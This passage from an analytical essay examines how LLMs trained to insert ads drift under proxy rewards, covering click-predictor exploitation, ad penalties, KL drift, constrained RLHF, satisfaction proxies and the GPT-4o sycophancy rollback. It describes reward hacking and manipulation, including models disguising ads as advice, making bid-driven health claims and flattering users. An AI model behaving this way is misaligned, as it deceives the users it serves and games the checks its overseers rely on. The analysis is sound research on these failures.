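| Same parts, with penalties aimed at the offending words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding predicted conversion to the reward multiplied predicted conversion by 3.5, but the ads became more repetitive and less accurate, relevant and compliant. Once the reward also covered those qualities, more than three quarters of the predicted gain disappeared. One explanation is that most of the gain was false, because the model had learned to repeat phrases that the predictor overrates. Another is that the pushier ads really would have sold more. Only a live test of the model trained without the quality rewards could show which is right. Wang and colleagues understandably report no such test, since it would have meant showing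 customers ads that often failed the company's own checks.

When the full system went live, conversions per showing were 9.19% higher than with Baidu's older production model. A model that only imitated successful ads gained 5.25% over the same baseline. Training on the reward therefore added about 4 percentage points in live use, or somewhat more if the imitation model's post-processing helped it.

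Repetition is a problem for a click predictor that scores each ad separately. A phrase may deserve its high score when one ad in fifty uses it, but if every ad uses it, people tire of it, and the predictor's scores can't reflect the change until fresh data arrive. Wang and colleagues counter this by penalising any run of two to ten words or characters that has become too common in the model's recent output. The diversity scores in the table come from the same formula, so they show that the model avoids the listed phrases but are weaker evidence that its ads are varied.

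### How much the predictor's mistakes cost LLM-Auction

Zhao and colleagues deliberately weakened their click predictor to see how this affected revenue. They treat the version trained directly on simulated clicks, which they call the oracle, as an upper limit. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the predictor scores an ad the user clicked above one the user ignored, averaged over users, so random guessing would give 0.5.

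| Source of the click estimates | Revenue per question | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor that could not see the reply | 76.45 | 0.639 |
| Predictor with half the click data | 130.21 | 0.671 |
| Full predictor | 170.86 | 0.687 |
| Simulated clicks, no predictor | 223.30 | – |

Small differences in ranking accuracy go with large differences in revenue. The version whose predictor didn't take the reply as input earned barely more than the untrained model, which earned 70.37. Such a predictor estimates the same click rate for an ad whether the text around it is clumsy or smooth, so the model can learn which ads to pick but not how to present them or how crowding affects clicks.

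Training with the full predictor earned 23% less than training with direct clicks. Almost all of this gap comes from the number of clicks, which was about 1.9 per reply with the predictor and 2.4 with direct clicks. The price per click was nearly the same, at 92 with the predictor and 93 with direct clicks. This makes sense because the bids are known exactly and only the click rates have to be estimated.

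The experiment measures how much revenue is lost to prediction error, but this loss could occur without the model exploiting the predictor's errors. A noisy predictor often labels the worse of two replies as better. The contradictory labels slow the model's progress in training, even if it never finds a systematic weakness in the predictor. If the model did exploit such a weakness, it would move towards text that the predictor overrates. Both effects lower revenue, so revenue alone cannot distinguish them.

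To test whether training exploits the predictor's errors, a researcher would compare the revenue it forecasts for each new version of the model with the revenue from actual clicks. Suppose the forecasts for three successive rounds are 120, 160 and 210, while the realised revenue is 115, 140 and 145. The gap widens from 5 to 65, which is the characteristic sign of exploitation, whereas a constant gap would point to ordinary error. Zhao and colleagues have all the data for this comparison but don't report it. They show that performance and ranking accuracy rose together from round to round, which is reassuring, but ranking can improve even while the forecasts become increasingly too high.

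Zhao and colleagues define "reward per question" with predicted clicks, but they appear to have computed the published figures from simulated clicks, so comparing reward with revenue probably can't show whether training exploits errors in the predictor. When they replaced the simulated user with a larger model, the untrained model's revenue fell by 18.8, from 70.4 to 51.6, and its reward fell by the same amount, from −218.0 to −236.8. A reward based on predicted clicks would be unlikely to track simulated clicks so closely.

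The oracle doesn't rule out gaming either, because it removes the click predictor but still uses a small language model to simulate the user. In that version, the simulated user clicked on 92% of the ads. Training may have produced excellent ads, or ads that get more clicks from this model than they would from people.

### Remedies aimed at the predictor

Refitting the predictor on fresh clicks directly addresses the shift to unfamiliar text, because the predictor learns from the replies that the model now writes. Gao and colleagues calculated the expected benefit for reinforcement learning, assuming that the constants *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances of the separate rounds add up. Splitting a total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, then adds *b* · *d* · ln *k* to the true reward. At the distance where a single round would peak, three rounds would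 give about 2.1 times as much true reward as one. These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment, and Gao and colleagues expected the calculation to fail once the rounds became too short.

Refitting does not reduce the losses from random error, because those lower *a*. Readers also have to see the overrated replies before their clicks can correct the predictor, and some evidence, such as a cancelled order, arrives weeks later. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be sensitive to delayed feedback and to "short-term click over-optimization" in a changing market. AdLlama used no refitting. It was trained in a single round on old data, which Jiang and colleagues name as a limitation.

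Averaging several predictors reduces random error. In the example of five equal replies, averaging four predictors with independent errors halves the standard deviation to 10 points, and the chosen reply is overrated by 12 points instead of 23. But predictors fitted to the same click log tend to share the same errors. If half of each predictor's error variance is common to all four, the overrating falls only to 18 points. An error such as the one about free returns would remain in full, because every predictor would have learned it from the same records. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

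An operator can also train on cautious estimates, which lower a reply's score when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose the model predicts 60 points for a conventional reply, give or take 5, and 70 points for an unusual one, give or take 20. Subtracting the margin leaves 55 and 50, so the conventional reply scores higher. Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved, for a simple class of reward models, that training on the best estimate can fail where training on a cautious one succeeds, provided the data cover good answers well enough.

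A reward that discounts uncertain click predictions would favour established brands, because new advertisers have few clicks on record and the predictions for their ads are the least certain. An operator could counter this by showing some unfamiliar ads at random to collect data, but readers would then see some bad ads.

Early stopping takes the fewest resources of the four remedies and is the only one AdLlama used. It can prevent the decline after the peak if the developer has a measure of quality that training hasn't optimised. AdLlama's second reward model was only partly independent of the first. It learned from different ads, so it could expose errors specific to the first model's sample, but both models learned from the same kind of clicks, so it would share any error common to those clicks. The human labels were independent of the clicks.

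For a model that writes ads into its answers, a small live trial of each saved version would be a better guide to real clicks than another predictor. But clicks can't reveal every problem, and human judges can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

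## What penalties on ads and on model drift prevent, and what they miss

A perfect click predictor would correct only the revenue term of the reward. When a single reward covers both income and the reader's interests, the reader's protection depends on the penalties the designer subtracts. Zhao and colleagues subtract points for the number of ads and for formatting errors, and use a KL penalty to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself.

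### The price of each extra ad

The reward in LLM-Auction is

reward = sum over ads of (bid × predicted click rate) − 10 × (number of ads)² − 500 if an ad has the wrong format

The penalty grows with the square of the number of ads, so each ad adds more to it than the one before. The penalty is 10 points for one ad and 40 for two, so the second adds 30. The table shows when another ad is expected to earn more than it adds to the penalty, assuming that every advertiser bids 100, the highest bid in the experiment, and that each ad has a 76% chance of a click, the trained model's average.

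| Ad | Extra revenue | Extra penalty | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76 | 10 | +66 |
| Second | 76 | 30 | +46 |
| Third | 76 | 50 | +26 |
| Fourth | 76 | 70 | +6 |
| Fifth | 76 | 90 | −14 |

Training therefore favours four ads at this bid. At a bid of 50, each ad brings in 38 points and training favours two. Both results assume that ads don't take clicks from each other.

Over-insertion means placing more ads, or less fitting ones, than users would accept on reflection. The penalty substantially reduced the number of ads in the experiment. Average reward rose by 300 points, from −218 before training to 82 after it. Higher revenue accounted for 100 of those points, and smaller penalties accounted for the other 200, because replies contained fewer ads and probably fewer formatting errors.

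This protection depends on the price of ads. If all bids doubled before Christmas and the formula stayed the same, training would favour eight ads instead of four. If bids rose tenfold, each ad would bring in 760 points and even the thirty-eighth would raise the score. Readers would stop clicking long before they reached that many ads, so falling clicks would limit the number of ads and the penalty would hardly matter.

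The weight of the penalty therefore has to change with ad prices. An operator could divide every bid by the average bid to cancel a general rise, but prices also differ between subjects. If insurers bid ten times as much as soup makers, people who ask about insurance will get more ads, and there is no reason to think they mind ads less. Scaling the bids within each subject would solve this, but the platform would give up income from its most profitable subjects.

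The penalty for a format error is larger than the penalty for seven ads. Each ad must carry its exact title and a code, which let the system record clicks and help readers see the ad in the text. Readers don't get this help with ads that the model leaves unmarked.

### What the count leaves out

The ad penalty deducts the same number of points whether or not an ad suits the question, and whether its claims are true or false. Zhao and colleagues published replies to the same questions from before and after training, which show what such a penalty fails to prevent. They chose the samples to illustrate improvements, and all of them come from one small model, so the samples can't show how often a problem occurs.

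One user asked for cheap, nutritious soups that elderly people and children could digest easily. Both the untrained and the trained model gave three recipes followed by an ad. The untrained model advertised a sofa, which it acknowledged was "unrelated to food". The trained model advertised a vitamin B12 supplement as "supporting mental clarity and appetite in both the elderly and children". It added, without evidence, that deficiencies are more common in autumn and winter. A seasonal pattern would be surprising because the body stores B12 for years.

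The supplement is the more relevant ad, as Zhao and colleagues say, but its health claim makes it look like part of the advice. A reader can more easily ignore a sofa ad in a soup recipe. Both replies get the same 10-point penalty because each contains one ad.

Another user wanted family hiking and camping routes near Shanghai. The untrained model put one ad, for children's shoes, at the end of its reply. The trained model put an ad for shoes after the first route and one for Bluetooth earphones after the second. It introduced the earphones with a warning to parents that wind or noise might distract children while camping, a problem the user had not raised. The researchers praise this reply for fitting the ads naturally into the text.

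The hiking reply ends by recommending an insulated water bottle, so that cold drinks don't upset anyone's stomach. This may be ordinary travel advice. The tip has no ad marker, so it doesn't count as an ad, and it earned nothing in the experiment because only marked ads could get clicks. But on a platform that earned money from later purchases, unmarked praise could bring in income without any penalty. Zhao and colleagues note that ads can work through product mentions and framing even if nobody clicks.

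Unmarked text can also make a click on a marked ad more likely. Suppose a shoe ad with a bid of 80 has a 50% chance of a click, which makes the reward 40 − 10 = 30. The model then adds a paragraph of apparent safety advice about ordinary trainers slipping on wet rock, and the chance of a click rises to 65%. The reward is now 52 − 10 = 42. The penalty stays at 10 because the reply still contains one ad, whether the warning is sound or exaggerated.

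The clearest sample concerns herbal teas for middle-aged and elderly people. One advertiser sold ginseng tea and bid 41, and another sold a product whose name translates as "Progesterone Tea". When the second advertiser bid 1, the trained model recommended the ginseng tea as particularly suitable for autumn and winter. When it bid 100, the model recommended the Progesterone Tea, said it "supports endocrine regulation", and didn't mention ginseng.

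The user's needs were the same in both cases. With bids of 100 and 41, the progesterone tea earns the higher reward as long as its predicted click rate is more than 41% of the ginseng tea's, so it can earn more reward even if it is much less attractive to the reader.

The penalty on ads may also explain why the ginseng tea disappeared. As a second ad, it would lower the reward by 30 points, and at a bid of 41 it would need a click rate of 73% to offset that. A penalty that reduces clutter can thus remove a cheaper rival that would have let the reader compare. One of the untrained replies also gave recipes for two homemade teas, using herbs such as astragalus and ginger. Neither trained reply includes a recipe, and the reward doesn't account for that loss.

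### Adding the missing terms

Zhao and colleagues admit that their reward is too coarse for real use. They would add terms such as accuracy, credibility, bias, disclosure and long-term trust. They warn that ads in answers may "blur the boundary between helpful recommendation and sponsored persuasion", which fairly describes the tea replies.

Some of these terms are practical. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG*, trained a model at Tencent that answers advertisers' support questions. Its reward has four parts:

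reward = faithfulness + style + 2 × safety + 2 × valid links

A language model judges faithfulness by comparing each answer with a correct one. A program accepts a link if it appears in the retrieved documents, or if it begins with an approved address and the page loads. Experts found invented content in 0.47% of answers from a model trained only by imitation, and in 0.13% after training on a reward that includes these checks. If they judged answers to all 3,000 questions in the dataset, the number with invented content fell from about 14 to 4.

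This is encouraging, but the model carried no ads and its reward had no revenue term, so no bid worked against accuracy. When Baidu added terms for accuracy, relevance and compliance to a reward based on predicted sales, most of the predicted gain disappeared. Tencent also had correct answers to compare with. A platform could similarly check a claim about B12 against medical sources, but no reference text states whether a worried parent would have been better off without a supplement.

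### What the KL penalty protects

The KL penalty is meant to protect whatever the designer forgot to include in the reward. At the optimum, the trained model's probability of giving a reply is proportional to π₀ · e^(reward / β), where π₀ is the reply's probability under the reference model. A high enough reward relative to β can therefore make any reply common, unless the reference model would never write it.

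A large change in the model's behaviour can also incur only a small drift penalty. Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of reply once in a million times, and training makes the model write it every time. The KL divergence is then ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and the drift penalty is 13.8 times β. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the penalty 1.4 points. One ad with a bid of 60 and a click rate of 20% adds 12 points and incurs an ad penalty of 10, so its net gain of 2 points would outweigh the drift penalty for a reply that the original model almost never wrote.

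In practice the model didn't move that far. The training loss uses the reward only to rank replies, so once one reply's lead over another passes the 10-point threshold, a larger lead has no further effect. The low learning rate and the small number of rounds probably limited the model's drift more than β did.

The drift penalty also depends on how unusual a reply is for the reference model, not on how much harm it does. If the reference model recommends two teas equally often and training makes it always recommend the higher bidder's, the KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. If training turned the reply into gibberish, the divergence would be in the hundreds. The penalty therefore protects fluency well but does little to keep advice impartial. It is weakest where the reference model had no clear preference, which is where readers are most likely to need an unbiased answer.

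What a drift penalty protects also depends on the reference model. In LLM-Auction, the reference model receives the same prompt as the trained one, with the list of ads, the bids and an instruction to insert ads where suitable. It inserted an average of 4.42 ads per reply, so a model with no drift would have kept inserting about that many. To protect the original advice, an operator would need to compare the trained model with one that had not been given the ads, at least for the parts of the reply outside the ads.

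The penalty also did not prevent every visible fault. Zhao and colleagues cut text from some published samples because the replies included the model's reasoning about where to put the ad. They also report that training a smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, became unstable and collapsed.

### Drift that adds up from round to round

In LLM-Auction, each round of training measures drift only from the previous round's model. If every round reached its optimum with the same rewards, the result after *k* rounds would be

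π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · e^(*k* · reward(*y*) / β)

A single round with β divided by *k* would give the same result. After six rounds, the KL penalty on total drift is effectively one sixth as strong as its nominal setting.

Suppose the original model writes pushy replies one time in a thousand, and their reward is 2β higher than that of other replies.

| Round | Drift measured from the original model | Drift measured from the previous round |
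|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 96% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 99% |

Further rounds have no effect when the reference model is fixed, and the pushy reply stays rare. But if the reference model changes between rounds, the pushy reply eventually becomes the usual one, although no single round looks alarming. Real rounds are shorter and the rewards change a little each time, so the figures show only the direction of the effect.

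Barro and colleagues penalise each ad-writing update for its distance from a reference model that stays fixed throughout. Even so, the biggest revenue gain in their simulated markets came entirely from the model using one rewarded feature more often. A fixed reference limits how far the model can drift in total, but the model can still drift entirely towards whatever the reward overvalues.

Limiting how much training can change the model also reduces revenue. Zhao and colleagues tried low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With simulated clicks in place of a click predictor, revenue was 138 per question, compared with 223 when training could change every weight. They ran this test to compare model sizes and did not report whether the model gave better advice with low-rank adaptation.

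### When a small drift is enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a model can sometimes exploit a faulty reward without changing much, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. The paper treats the reward as true value plus an error and considers how often very large errors occur. Extreme errors become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

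If the rewards have a heavy tail, a model can raise its average reward by any amount while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero, by making enormous errors in the reward slightly more common. Suppose the chance of an error above *t* points is 1/*t*². The original model produces an error above 1,000 points once in a million replies. If training raises this to once in a hundred, the average reward goes up by at least 10 points and the KL divergence is about 0.08. With errors above a million points, one reply in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to 0.00015. Almost every reply is unchanged, so users are no better off than with the original model.

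With light tails this can't happen, because a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty makes the true value rise indefinitely.

Researchers tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and one with 7 billion. Scores for text written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, though the results on random text were ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores found little to exploit. Using the best string in 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

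They doubt that real errors are independent of quality. For example, a judge might score very good and very bad answers exactly but make large mistakes on middling ones. The highest scores would then go to middling answers that the judge overrated, and stricter selection would keep choosing them. They use this kind of dependence to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

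LLM-Auction avoids the heavy-tailed case because its reward is bounded. No bid exceeds 100 and no click rate exceeds 100%, so the highest reward is 250, for five ads that are certain to get clicks. A platform that trained on the value of sales would have less protection, because one order can be worth thousands of times as much as another. It could cap the value of each sale in the reward. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can cause other problems, since a trading program with capped rewards would ignore its largest gains and losses. This seems a smaller worry for an assistant, because a reader loses nothing if the model has no incentive to pursue the largest sales.

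### Qualities that the reward omits

A reward that covers only some of what matters can cause harm even when the measurements are exact. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this must happen. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the attributes compete for a limited resource. The person gives a machine a fixed reward that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps optimising until the reward can go no higher.

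Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource for an attribute in the reward, and score higher.

Suppose a model writes a twelve-sentence answer about a damp bedroom. Some sentences promote products, some answer the question directly, and some give warnings and alternatives, such as checking for a leaking pipe. The value of each kind is the square root of its number of sentences, so the first few add the most value. The reward counts the first two kinds but not the third.

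| | Before training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that promote products | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sentences that answer the question | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Warnings and alternatives | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Reward | 3.24 | 4.00 | 4.90 |
| Total value | 5.69 | 6.00 | 4.90 |

The reward rises throughout, while the total value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. The omission does no harm early on, because the answer starts with plenty of warnings and hardly any products, and a few product suggestions are worth more than the sixth warning. An operator who checked the results midway would conclude that the reward was working.

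Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. The proxy covers the first two because they are easier to measure. Total utility again rises and then drops, and the same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which harm is unlimited. If pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, then optimisation eventually drives total utility below any given level. For example, an answer that already omits every warning can still get worse by adding false reassurance.

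The assumptions don't all fit a chatbot. An operator can stop training early or change the reward, and some features of a good answer, such as correct grammar, take no space away from product suggestions. But warnings, cheaper alternatives and advice to buy nothing do compete with ads, both for space and for the reader's next click, so they are most at risk if the reward leaves them out.

One of two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to forbid the machine to change the attributes the reward omits, so that any gain in reward is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when nobody has a full list of those attributes. A KL penalty is a crude attempt at this remedy. It discourages large changes in the probabilities the model gives to text, but a small change in those probabilities can still remove the one sentence about the pipe.

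The other remedy is to update the reward as conditions change, so that it always covers what matters most at the time. In the example, the operator would have to add warnings to the reward by the midpoint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the machine doesn't waste resources and moves slowly compared with the updates. LLM-Auction refits its click predictor between rounds, which improves the estimate of one attribute but isn't this kind of update, because it adds no new attributes to the reward.

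### Limits in place of penalties

A penalty sets the price of a harm and lets the amount vary. Developers can also set the amount and let the price vary. Safe RLHF, a method by Dai and colleagues, does this for chatbots that should be both helpful and harmless. People judge the two qualities separately, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains. A reward model learns from the judgements of helpfulness, and a cost model learns from the judgements of harm. Training then seeks the highest average reward whose average cost does not exceed a limit *d*. To do so, it maximises

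average of [ reward − μ · (cost − *d*) ]

where μ, the multiplier, is a penalty weight that training adjusts. It goes up while the cost is above the limit and down while it is below.

For ads, the cost could be the number of ads and the limit an average of two. Suppose an answer has room for four ads, worth 76, 60, 45 and 20 points. The multiplier μ starts at 0 and rises after each round by 10 points for every ad above the limit. The model first shows all four ads, so μ rises to 20, which cancels the value of the fourth ad, and the model drops it. With three ads, μ rises by 10 a round until it reaches 50, more than the third ad is worth, and the model drops that one too. With two ads left, μ stops rising.

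If all bids rise tenfold, a fixed penalty of 50 points per ad lets in all four. The multiplier rises to 450, and the answer returns to two ads. This solves the problem with LLM-Auction's formula, but the increase takes 32 rounds, during which readers get three or four ads.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a training run in which the multiplier rose while the model's cost exceeded the limit and fell once the cost was below it. The adjustment took only 20 training steps, less than an hour, because the researchers started from a model they had already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2.

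### Ways a limit can fail

Adjusting the multiplier in large steps can keep the model from settling at the limit. If the multiplier in the example moves by 20 points for each ad above or below the limit, it soon swings between 40 and 60 indefinitely, and the answers alternate between three ads and one. The average is two, but no version of the model shows two, so whichever version the operator releases will show the wrong number. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) is about training methods whose final model settles, which is what an operator needs.

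A multiplier with a ceiling can fail to enforce the limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines the multiplier to a fixed range when it applies its method to chatbot safety. With a ceiling of 300 in the example, three ads would appear after the tenfold rise in bids, because each is worth more than the ceiling. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier. A fixed penalty can enforce a limit if it applies only above the limit and is large enough. In the example, a penalty of 500 points for every ad beyond the second would keep the third ad out until bids had risen more than elevenfold.

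Limits on an average also allow bad individual cases. If 90% of answers carry one ad and 10% carry eleven, the average is two. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that replaces the limit on the average with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes. An operator could use such a method to tighten or loosen a limit on ads with equal ease, without retraining.

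Finally, a model may meet its limit in training and break it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee against this, and it sets a stricter standard, under which the model must meet the limit with high probability. Suppose a model averages 1.95 ads per answer over 1,000 test answers, with a standard deviation of 1.5. This is below a limit of two, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true average is 2.03, so the model would not pass. Such a test covers only questions like those in the sample, so the average could still rise if users start asking more about shopping.

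### What to limit and how to measure it

Someone still has to choose the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* reports that loosening the limit made its model more helpful but less harmless. It uses a limit of 1.495, on the cost model's scale, because that gave a good balance between the two. Choosing a limit takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a penalty weight, but a limit of two ads per answer is easier to explain to a user than a weight of 10 on the square of the number of ads.

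Whether a limit or a penalty is better probably depends on the harm. Engineers who prefer penalties have a reasonable argument when it comes to the number of ads, since a strict limit excludes an extra ad even when it is unusually useful or valuable. For false health claims, that flexibility is a fault. If the penalty is 50 points, a claim that adds 60 points of revenue still gets in, so an advertiser who pays enough can mislead users. A limit close to zero on such claims prevents this, provided that something detects them.

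Violations are easiest to detect when a program can check for them. Software can count marked ads, check that a link works and reject a reply that breaks the rule, whatever the model learned in training. Microsoft's gate, which has a double penalty for showing ads where none belong, relies on human labels to define a mistake. Judgements of harm or satisfaction usually come from a learned model, and the safety experiments use such models to measure the harm they penalise.

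A limit on a satisfaction proxy therefore has the same faults as the proxy. Suppose an operator requires that users dismiss no more than 1% of ads, and the current rate is 1.5%. The model could drop its least relevant ads, which would lose 40 points of revenue per answer. It could also word its ads like ordinary advice, and users would dismiss fewer of them because they no longer recognised them as ads. Training would favour the second change because it loses no revenue and may bring more clicks. Raising the multiplier wouldn't help, because it increases the reward for every change that lowers dismissals, including changes that only disguise the ads.

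## Whether satisfaction measures capture what users would endorse on reflection

A model that lowers its dismissal rate by disguising ads improves a satisfaction proxy but leaves its readers worse off. Dismissals may be an unusually weak proxy, but alternatives such as time spent, ratings and surveys also record what people do or say at a particular moment, and people often do things they later regret.

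### A user with two sets of preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. Like the host, the platform in the paper's model wants its users to be happy and has no profit motive, but it can observe only how long they stay.

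In the model, a user reads one item after another, and four parameters determine the outcome. An impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a considered self, which looks ahead, decide when to stop. The model treats the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones.

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- *W* is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.
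- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item whatever the considered self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

expected items read = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* · *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the items the considered self wants. The second covers items the user reads after having had enough, which bring no value and reduce welfare by *W* each. If the expected welfare is negative, the considered self stays away. The table uses invented values of 1.5 for *v*, 1 for *W* and 0.8 for *q*.

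| Moreishness (*p*) | Items read per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | none, the user quits | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, if the platform can change only the moreishness of its content, use peaks exactly where the user's welfare reaches zero. In the example, a platform that tracked only use would see it grow by half before the user quit for no apparent reason.

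More use isn't always bad. Suppose that the more an item makes users want another, the more valuable it is, so that *v* is 1.5 + *p*. Welfare then rises from 2.5 to 4.0 as use goes from 5 items to about 6. If the platform keeps increasing use, it reaches nearly 12 items and welfare falls to zero.

Even without impulsiveness, use can also rise while the user's welfare falls, if content takes longer to deliver what people came for. With *p* at 0, raising *q* to 0.9 and lowering *v* to 1.2 doubles use to 10 items and cuts welfare from 2.5 to 2.0. An assistant that spread a simple answer over several replies would have this effect.

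Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using small surveys to check how far to trust the plentiful usage data. One survey could ask people how long they wanted to stay, for comparison with how long they stayed. With *p* at 0.67, the user wanted 5 items and read 7. Eliminating this gap would be a poor goal, though, because a person who never visits has no gap.

Another survey could ask whether people were happier after longer sessions, but the result can mislead. By the paper's formula for sessions of a given length, with *p* at 0.67, average welfare is 3.3 for a session of 20 items, 0.5 for a single item and almost zero for five to seven items. The longest sessions look best because they mostly occur when the considered self wants to go on. Yet moreishness has reduced overall average welfare from 2.5 to 0.5, and the platform would find this loss only by comparing its current content with a less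 moreish version.

The model also assumes that users know what a visit is worth to them, which is why they eventually quit. Hidden sponsorship would undermine that assumption. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the items seem to be worth 1.5 each, but bad purchases lower their real value to 1.1. The user expects to gain 1.5 from each visit and keeps coming back, but each visit actually leaves them 0.5 worse off.

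### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter, now X, was a good place to test whether people prefer the feed they use more. Its default feed ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and viewing time, and users could switch to a chronological feed. The company's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend longer on the platform.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

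Participants rated tweets in the engagement-ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the time-ordered feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

The two differences in rating are small and go in opposite directions. An assistant could have the same problem. OpenAI says about a fifth of ChatGPT's queries have direct commercial intent. If ratings fell by 0.18 standard deviations on that fifth and rose by 0.06 on the rest, the average would still rise by about 0.01 standard deviations, and an operator who watched only the average would conclude that users were slightly happier.

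Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that showed each person the ten tweets they said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want therefore removes some of the effects of impulse, but it still favours content that takes their side. In a similar survey about an assistant, users would probably give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

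This last analysis was exploratory, and the simulated feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person. The participants came from a website for paid tasks and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study is evidence about the gap between engagement and stated preference, but it doesn't show how people would judge sponsored content, because the researchers left out ads.

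### The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o

A satisfaction signal failed in OpenAI's own product. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the update "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback" from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes had weakened the influence of OpenAI's main reward signal.

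Giving more weight to a second reward signal can make training favour flattery, even if the main signal's scores stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 30% of the reward, the honest reply scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.62. At 50%, the honest reply scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70, so training now favours flattery.

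OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user may enjoy one flattering reply but get tired of the tenth, and a thumbs-up on the first can't reflect that.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's evaluations before release also missed the problem. OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style, but had not specifically told them to look for flattery. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users had reacted positively in A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions.

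If a company trains a model to earn users' approval, users will probably approve of it in a test, so the test adds little independent evidence. The unease of OpenAI's testers about its update was separate evidence, but the company gave it less weight than users' approval. This is all OpenAI's own account. The update combined several changes, and outsiders can't tell how much of the model's flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

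Users noticed the flattery within days and complained loudly, because it was easy to recognise. They would be much less likely to notice or complain about a model that had learned to mention a sponsor's air purifier slightly more often.

### Users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown a worse version of this failure in simulation five months earlier. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, Llama talked to users played by another language model, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained Llama on those labels.

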